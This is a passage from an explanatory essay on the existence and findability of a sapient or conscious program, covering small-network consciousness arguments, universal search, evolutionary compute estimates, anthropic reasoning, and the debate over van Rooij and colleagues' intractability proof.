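This standard would also restrict which optimisations she could make. She could still leave out physical detail that made no difference to the organisation, which would avoid much of the computation needed to simulate the brain's hardware. But a more efficient method of thinking would usually have different internal parts, so using it could remove the guarantee that the experiences were the same. The new program might still be conscious in its own way, as Block's Martians might be, but its similarity to the emulation would no longer be a reason to think so.

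### Very small networks

Very small networks may meet the conditions that theories set for consciousness. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, point out that two neurons connected to each other form a feedback loop, so they are conscious if feedback is enough for consciousness. Three connected neurons can fire in synchrony, which is another proposed condition. Seven are enough for a network in which groups compete and the winner settles into a stable pattern.

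Requiring complexity helps less than one might expect. In 1998 Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure that is high when a closely connected cluster has many possible states and only weak links to its surroundings. Herzog and colleagues describe a network of nine neurons, in three clusters of three, that scores highly on it. They infer that such conditions may well be necessary for consciousness but can't be sufficient.

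Size alone doesn't seem to be the missing condition, though a supporter might answer that consciousness also takes a large number of neurons. Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its immediate neighbours. There is no obvious reason to think this line is conscious if a line of three isn't.

Another answer is to accept that tiny networks are slightly conscious. This leads to what Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, call the large network argument. If fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a human brain may contain billions of conscious parts, and a theory has to explain why a person seems to have only one consciousness. Integrated information theory addresses this by counting only the system with the highest φ and excluding those that overlap with it.

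The small-network argument assumes that nine neurons feel nothing. That seems right to most people, but nobody can test it. Researchers can compare what a person sees consciously with what affects her behaviour without her noticing, but no comparable experiment exists for a network that can't report anything.

### The smallest sapient program and the smallest conscious one

These arguments make it necessary to separate three quantities. Let M be the least computing that a sapient program could use, as before. Let C be the least that a conscious program could use, and B the least for a program that is both. Any program that is both sapient and conscious is also an example of each, so

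B ≥ M and B ≥ C.

If a simulation of nine simple neurons could be conscious, C would be tiny. At 40 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, the simulation would need 360,000 FLOP/s. It couldn't reason or hold a conversation, so we couldn't use it to estimate M. If integrated information theory is right, C and B are undefined for an ordinary computer, because no program could make it conscious.

The computing power used by a working emulation that was both sapient and conscious would be an upper bound on all three quantities. Suppose the emulation used 10^18 FLOP/s, and a programmer reduced this to 10^14 without removing any of its abilities. M would then be at most 10^14, but the bound on B would fall to 10^14 only if the optimised program was still conscious.

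B may still be close to M. Chandaria and colleagues argue that the features theories associate with consciousness overlap closely with those general intelligence needs, although they call this part of their work speculative and highly contested. For example, making information widely available lets a system use what it has learned in one task for another. Doerig and colleagues similarly suggest that brains have feedback because it lets them do more with fewer neurons. A programmer who wanted only the smallest sapient program might therefore keep both features for their efficiency, without intending to preserve consciousness.

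## If such a program exists, could anyone find it?

A programmer can only optimise an emulation once she has one, and nobody has one. The emulation argument shows at most that a sapient program exists, just as every combination lock has a combination that opens it. A thief facing three dials of ten digits can try all 1,000 combinations in an hour or so. If the lock had 30 dials, he would never finish, even though the right combination would still exist.

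### Trying every program

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a universal search, which works on any problem whose answers a computer can check and will eventually find an answer if one exists. The search tries every program, but it can't run each one to the end, because some never stop, so it divides the time into rounds. In round k, it runs every program of length l, from one bit up to k bits, for 2^(k−l) steps, and checks whatever each one prints. Every program eventually gets as much time as it needs, but short ones get it sooner.

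Suppose a ten-bit program solves the problem in eight steps. It gets eight steps in round 13, since 2^(13−10) = 8. There are 2^l programs of length l, so each length takes 2^k steps in round k, and the whole round takes k × 2^k steps. Rounds 1 to 13 add up to 196,610 steps, not counting the checks, and a laptop would finish them in well under a second.

In general, a search finds a program of l bits that needs t steps after roughly 2^l × t steps, ignoring smaller factors. A program of a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, is tiny by modern standards, but there are 2^1,000,000 programs of that length, a number with more than 300,000 digits. If every one of the 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had tested 10^18 programs a second since the Big Bang, they would have tested every program of up to about 380 bits, which is about as long as 48 letters of text.

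The search also needs a test for sapience, and nobody has an exact one. The search stops at the first program that passes, so with a short test it might stop at one that only has a trick for passing. A test lasting weeks would be far too slow to run on so many candidates.

People write useful programs much longer than a million bits, so they don't search like this. If you could see whether changing any one bit made a million-bit program better, you could correct the bits one at a time and finish in about a million trials. Ordinary code doesn't allow this, because one wrong bit can stop the whole program from working. Training a neural network comes closer, because a small change in a connection strength usually changes the network's performance only slightly. The difficulty of finding a sapient program therefore depends less on its length than on whether a half-right version is noticeably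 better than a wrong one.

### What evolution found, and at what cost

Evolution seems to show that this kind of gradual search can succeed. In Chalmers's version of the argument, an unthinking process produced human intelligence, so people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Blindly trying 10^40 programs would cover every program up to about 130 bits long. The human genome holds about six billion bits, so even if only a thousandth of it matters, evolution can't have found it by brute force. It must have benefited greatly from partial successes, such as a slightly better eye or memory.

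Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments that people confuse. The first is that if evolution produced intelligence, doing so can't be extremely difficult, so clever engineers will probably manage it too. This argument requires some independent reason to think that engineers are good at such problems. The second is that engineers could repeat evolution's search on a computer. This one requires an estimate of how much computation the search would take.

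The best-known estimate, from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), is that nervous systems did about 10^41 FLOP of computation over the whole of evolution. A computer doing 10^18 FLOP/s would take about 3 × 10^15 years to do that much, more than 200,000 times the age of the universe. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The evolutionary comparison is one of six that Cotra uses to estimate how much computation it would take to develop TAI with the methods of 2020 (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*). According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she treats computing as a key bottleneck to progress in AI.

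Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation. They suppose that 10^25 neurons are alive at any time, about a tenth of them in insects, and that a computer simulates a billion years of their activity in one year. They conclude that it would need between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the model neurons are. (The costs per neuron that they list start at about 1 FLOP/s, which would make the lower figure 10^34. A year at that speed comes to 3 × 10^41 FLOP, close to Cotra's total.)

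A deliberate search could avoid much of this work. Evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence, and much of the work went into such things as immune systems and mutations that are always fatal. Shulman and Bostrom say the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, as far as anyone knows. A reduction of 10 orders of magnitude would lower Cotra's 10^41 to 10^31, which would take the same computer about 300,000 years, while a reduction of 25 would lower the time to a hundredth of a second.

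The search could also take more computation, because creatures evolved on a whole planet, which a programmer would have to simulate. The forum post *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* gives this as a reason not to treat Cotra's figure as an upper bound. Shulman and Bostrom expect a much simpler artificial world to be a better place to evolve a reasoning program than a copy of nature, but nobody has evolved a sapient program in either kind of world. Evolving robots in the real world would avoid the simulation, but they would have to live at normal speed, and important steps in their evolution might take millions of years.

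### Observers always find that evolution succeeded

Both arguments assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Suppose instead that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. In a large enough universe it would still evolve somewhere, and whoever evolved there would find that evolution had produced them. They would find the same thing if intelligence evolved on nearly every planet with life, so humans can't infer from their own existence alone which is true. Shulman and Bostrom complain that earlier versions of the argument ignored this observation selection effect.

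How much it matters depends on a dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. There are vastly more of them if intelligence evolves easily, so the assumption makes it almost incredible that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve. Even if the other evidence made extreme difficulty a trillion trillion times as probable as the alternative, someone who accepted the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will find this conclusion too strong for so little evidence.

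Under the rival self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Every member of that group comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so its evolution here is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily. But some other facts about Earth do provide evidence of how easily things evolve. Suppose that echolocation exists either on all planets with observers or on one in a hundred. Observers don't need echolocation to exist, so finding bats on Earth multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by a hundred.

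In the same way, Shulman and Bostrom look for intelligence in animals that aren't human ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system, so octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from us. Crows did too. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal therefore doesn't seem to take much luck.

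This evidence doesn't cover every step towards human intelligence. The wormlike ancestor already had neurons, which arose only once and might have been very hard to evolve. It may also have had some obscure gene that all its intelligent descendants needed. Human abilities have evolved only once on Earth, although the first species to evolve them might prevent others from doing so. A crow's brain might also work in a way that can't be extended to human reasoning, just as a chess program can't easily be extended to other tasks.

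The timing of evolution provides further evidence. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.5 billion years in all, and people appeared with about 1.1 billion still to go. Suppose that intelligence required n "hard steps" in order, each of which would usually take longer than the whole 5.5 billion years. The chance of completing them all by time t is roughly proportional to t^n. So among the rare planets that succeed, the fraction that finish at least as early as Earth did is about

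(4.4 / 5.5)^n = 0.8^n.

For seven steps that is 21 per cent, a figure Robin Hanson calculated in 1998. For a hundred steps it is about 2 in ten billion. Earth's history therefore counts strongly against hundreds of hard steps. It is also unlikely that more than one occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated, because the steps would usually be hundreds of millions of years apart.

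But the formula limits only the number of steps, not how hard each one was. Hanson compares them to locks that a burglar must pick within an hour. If we hear only about burglars who succeed, they will have spent about as long on a lock that takes a million years on average as on one that takes ten hours. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that the timing of human evolution suggests intelligence is rare. The typical time that intelligence takes to evolve could be almost anything, so it is unlikely to be close to a planet's lifetime. If it were much shorter, people would probably have appeared much earlier, which means it is probably much longer.

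Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument still holds in a weakened form. Its strongest part is that if the only very lucky events came before the first nervous systems, engineers would not need to repeat them, because they already have working models of neurons and don't have to reinvent the cell.

### A claimed proof that learning cannot work

Most AI developers train programs on examples of what people have written or done, rather than repeating evolution. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that producing anything with human-like cognition this way is intractable, and so can't be done in practice, even though a suitable program exists.

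A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) defines polynomial time as at most Xn^y steps on an input of length n, for some fixed numbers X and y. For an input of length 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can sample as often as she likes from a distribution D of human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation s, written as n bits, with something a person might do in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might display in situation s. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A such that

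Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the chance that A does something human-like in a situation drawn from D, and |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a random choice would. Dr Ingenia only has to find, with probability δ(n), a program that beats random choice by ε(n). Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be very small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For example, if people might do any of 4 things out of 16, a random choice has a 25 per cent chance of being human-like. With n = 100 and ε(n) = 1/n², the program would need to reach only 25.01 per cent.

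The other assumptions are generous too. The data contain no errors, Dr Ingenia may use any learning method anyone could invent, and human cognition is a form of computation. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that every algorithm she considers runs quickly, so any difficulty must come from finding the program, not running it.

Their proof, which they call the Ingenia Theorem, uses a problem named Perfect-vs-Chance. You can sample pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y has one, and you are promised that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y from x, or no program that short does more than negligibly better than a coin toss. You must decide which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so different. A fast method for it would therefore give a fast method for every problem whose solutions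 are quick to check. Almost all researchers believe that is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

The reduction then goes as follows.

1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Give M its pairs, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and set K to k.
3. Run M many times, and test each program it produces on fresh pairs.
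4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If none does, answer that there isn't one.
5. This would be right with high probability and would take polynomial time, so Perfect-vs-Chance would be tractable. It isn't, so M can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may seem human in casual use but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that building a mind in pieces wouldn't help, because if people could quickly make and join the pieces, they would have a fast method for building the whole mind.

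### Arbitrary data and human data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the flaw in the second step. M was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives it pairs from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A method might learn human behaviour well and fail completely on other distributions. If M must instead learn every such distribution, the proof works, but it shows only that no method can learn everything, which researchers already knew.

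To make the mistake obvious, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to label the photographs is intractable, though programs have done it since 2012. It would give the same result for learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

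He also compares the proof with a problem called SAT, which asks whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every condition in a list is met. SAT is NP-hard in general, but easy if each condition mentions only two variables. You have to look at a particular list to show that it is hard. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and people rarely produce random strings of letters.

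Van Rooij and colleagues say that because they assumed ideal conditions, the real task is at least as hard as the one they analysed. Guerzhoy answers that they made the task easier in some ways, such as by assuming perfect data, but may have made it much harder by allowing arbitrary distributions. This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about people.

He sees three barriers to repairing it. First, proving that human behaviour is hard to learn requires a mathematical description of it, which nobody has. Second, a proof could instead focus on some part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn, such as the results people get when they carry out complicated algorithms. But people usually do this with pen and paper, and if the training data include their working, learning may be easy. If the data leave it out, the task may be hard only because someone has hidden the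 useful part, as when a person encodes a message with a secret key. Third, every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a bias that suits natural images, and a proof would have to show that no bias suits human behaviour.

Van Rooij and colleagues' proof has a further difficulty, because they grant that some program generates human behaviour. A method that ignores the data and prints that program would count as a very fast way to "learn" the distribution of human behaviour. Nobody could write this method without already knowing the program, but its existence means that learning a single distribution of this kind cannot be intractable in the formal sense. Only learning a whole family of distributions can be, so anyone repairing the proof would have to explain which family human behaviour belongs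 to.

Even a successful proof might not apply to sapience, because a sapient program needs an adult's abilities but needn't respond as an adult would. For example, a chess program that always played better moves than people do would score badly at choosing the moves people make. The same distinction means that the AI systems that proved new theorems in 2026 don't refute van Rooij and colleagues, who could accept those theorems and still deny that the systems behave like people.

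The approach still has supporters. In November 2025, Against Professional Philosophy set out related proofs about scientists who try to work out which function or algorithm produced their data. The proofs show that, even with complete, error-free data, this task is at least as hard as a version of SAT. They also concern the general task, so Guerzhoy's question about which cases are hard applies to them too. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning will succeed.

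### Copying instead of searching

A brain emulation would avoid most of this search because evolution has already done it. Copying a million-bit program means reading a million bits, not trying 2^1,000,000 alternatives, and whoever copies it doesn't have to understand it. The Ingenia Theorem wouldn't apply even if it were sound, because Dr Ingenia sees only what people do in various situations, while someone with a brain scan can also see inside the brain.

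Copying a brain would still require a scan that records enough detail, the rules for how each part of the brain changes, and a computer, body and surroundings for the copy. Most of the necessary brain data are missing, and Landgrebe and Smith think nobody will ever have an adequate model.

If the data has gaps, scientists still have to do part of the search. Suppose a scan leaves 1,000 yes-or-no facts about the brain's cells undecided. If scientists can test each fact separately, they need 1,000 experiments. If they can only run the whole simulation and see whether it thinks, they might have to try up to 2^1,000 combinations. The real number is probably in between, because a simulation with a few mistakes might still work fairly well and help them find those mistakes.

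A programmer who started from a working emulation and looked for smaller programs by changing one part at a time might also get stuck. The smallest sapient program might be as different from a brain as merge sort is from bubble sort, and nobody can turn bubble sort into merge sort by deleting lines and checking that it still sorts.

### How much a proof of possibility is worth

Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". In chess, for example, mathematicians have known for about a century that perfect play exists, meaning that either one side can force a win or both can force a draw. Nobody knows which, and the proof didn't help anyone build Deep Blue or Stockfish. Yet those programs beat the best human players without playing perfectly.

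The emulation argument has more practical value than the proof about chess, because brains are working examples that people can study and perhaps copy. It also rebuts the claim that research on sapient programs must fail because only a brain could think. But it can't support the claim that such a program is inevitable. As van Rooij and colleagues rightly say, supporting that claim would take a method that finds the program in a realistic time, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved such a method exists. For someone deciding whether to fund a search for a sapient program, or to prepare for its success, the argument is a good reason not to put the chance at zero, but it helps little in choosing between 1 per cent and 90 per cent.
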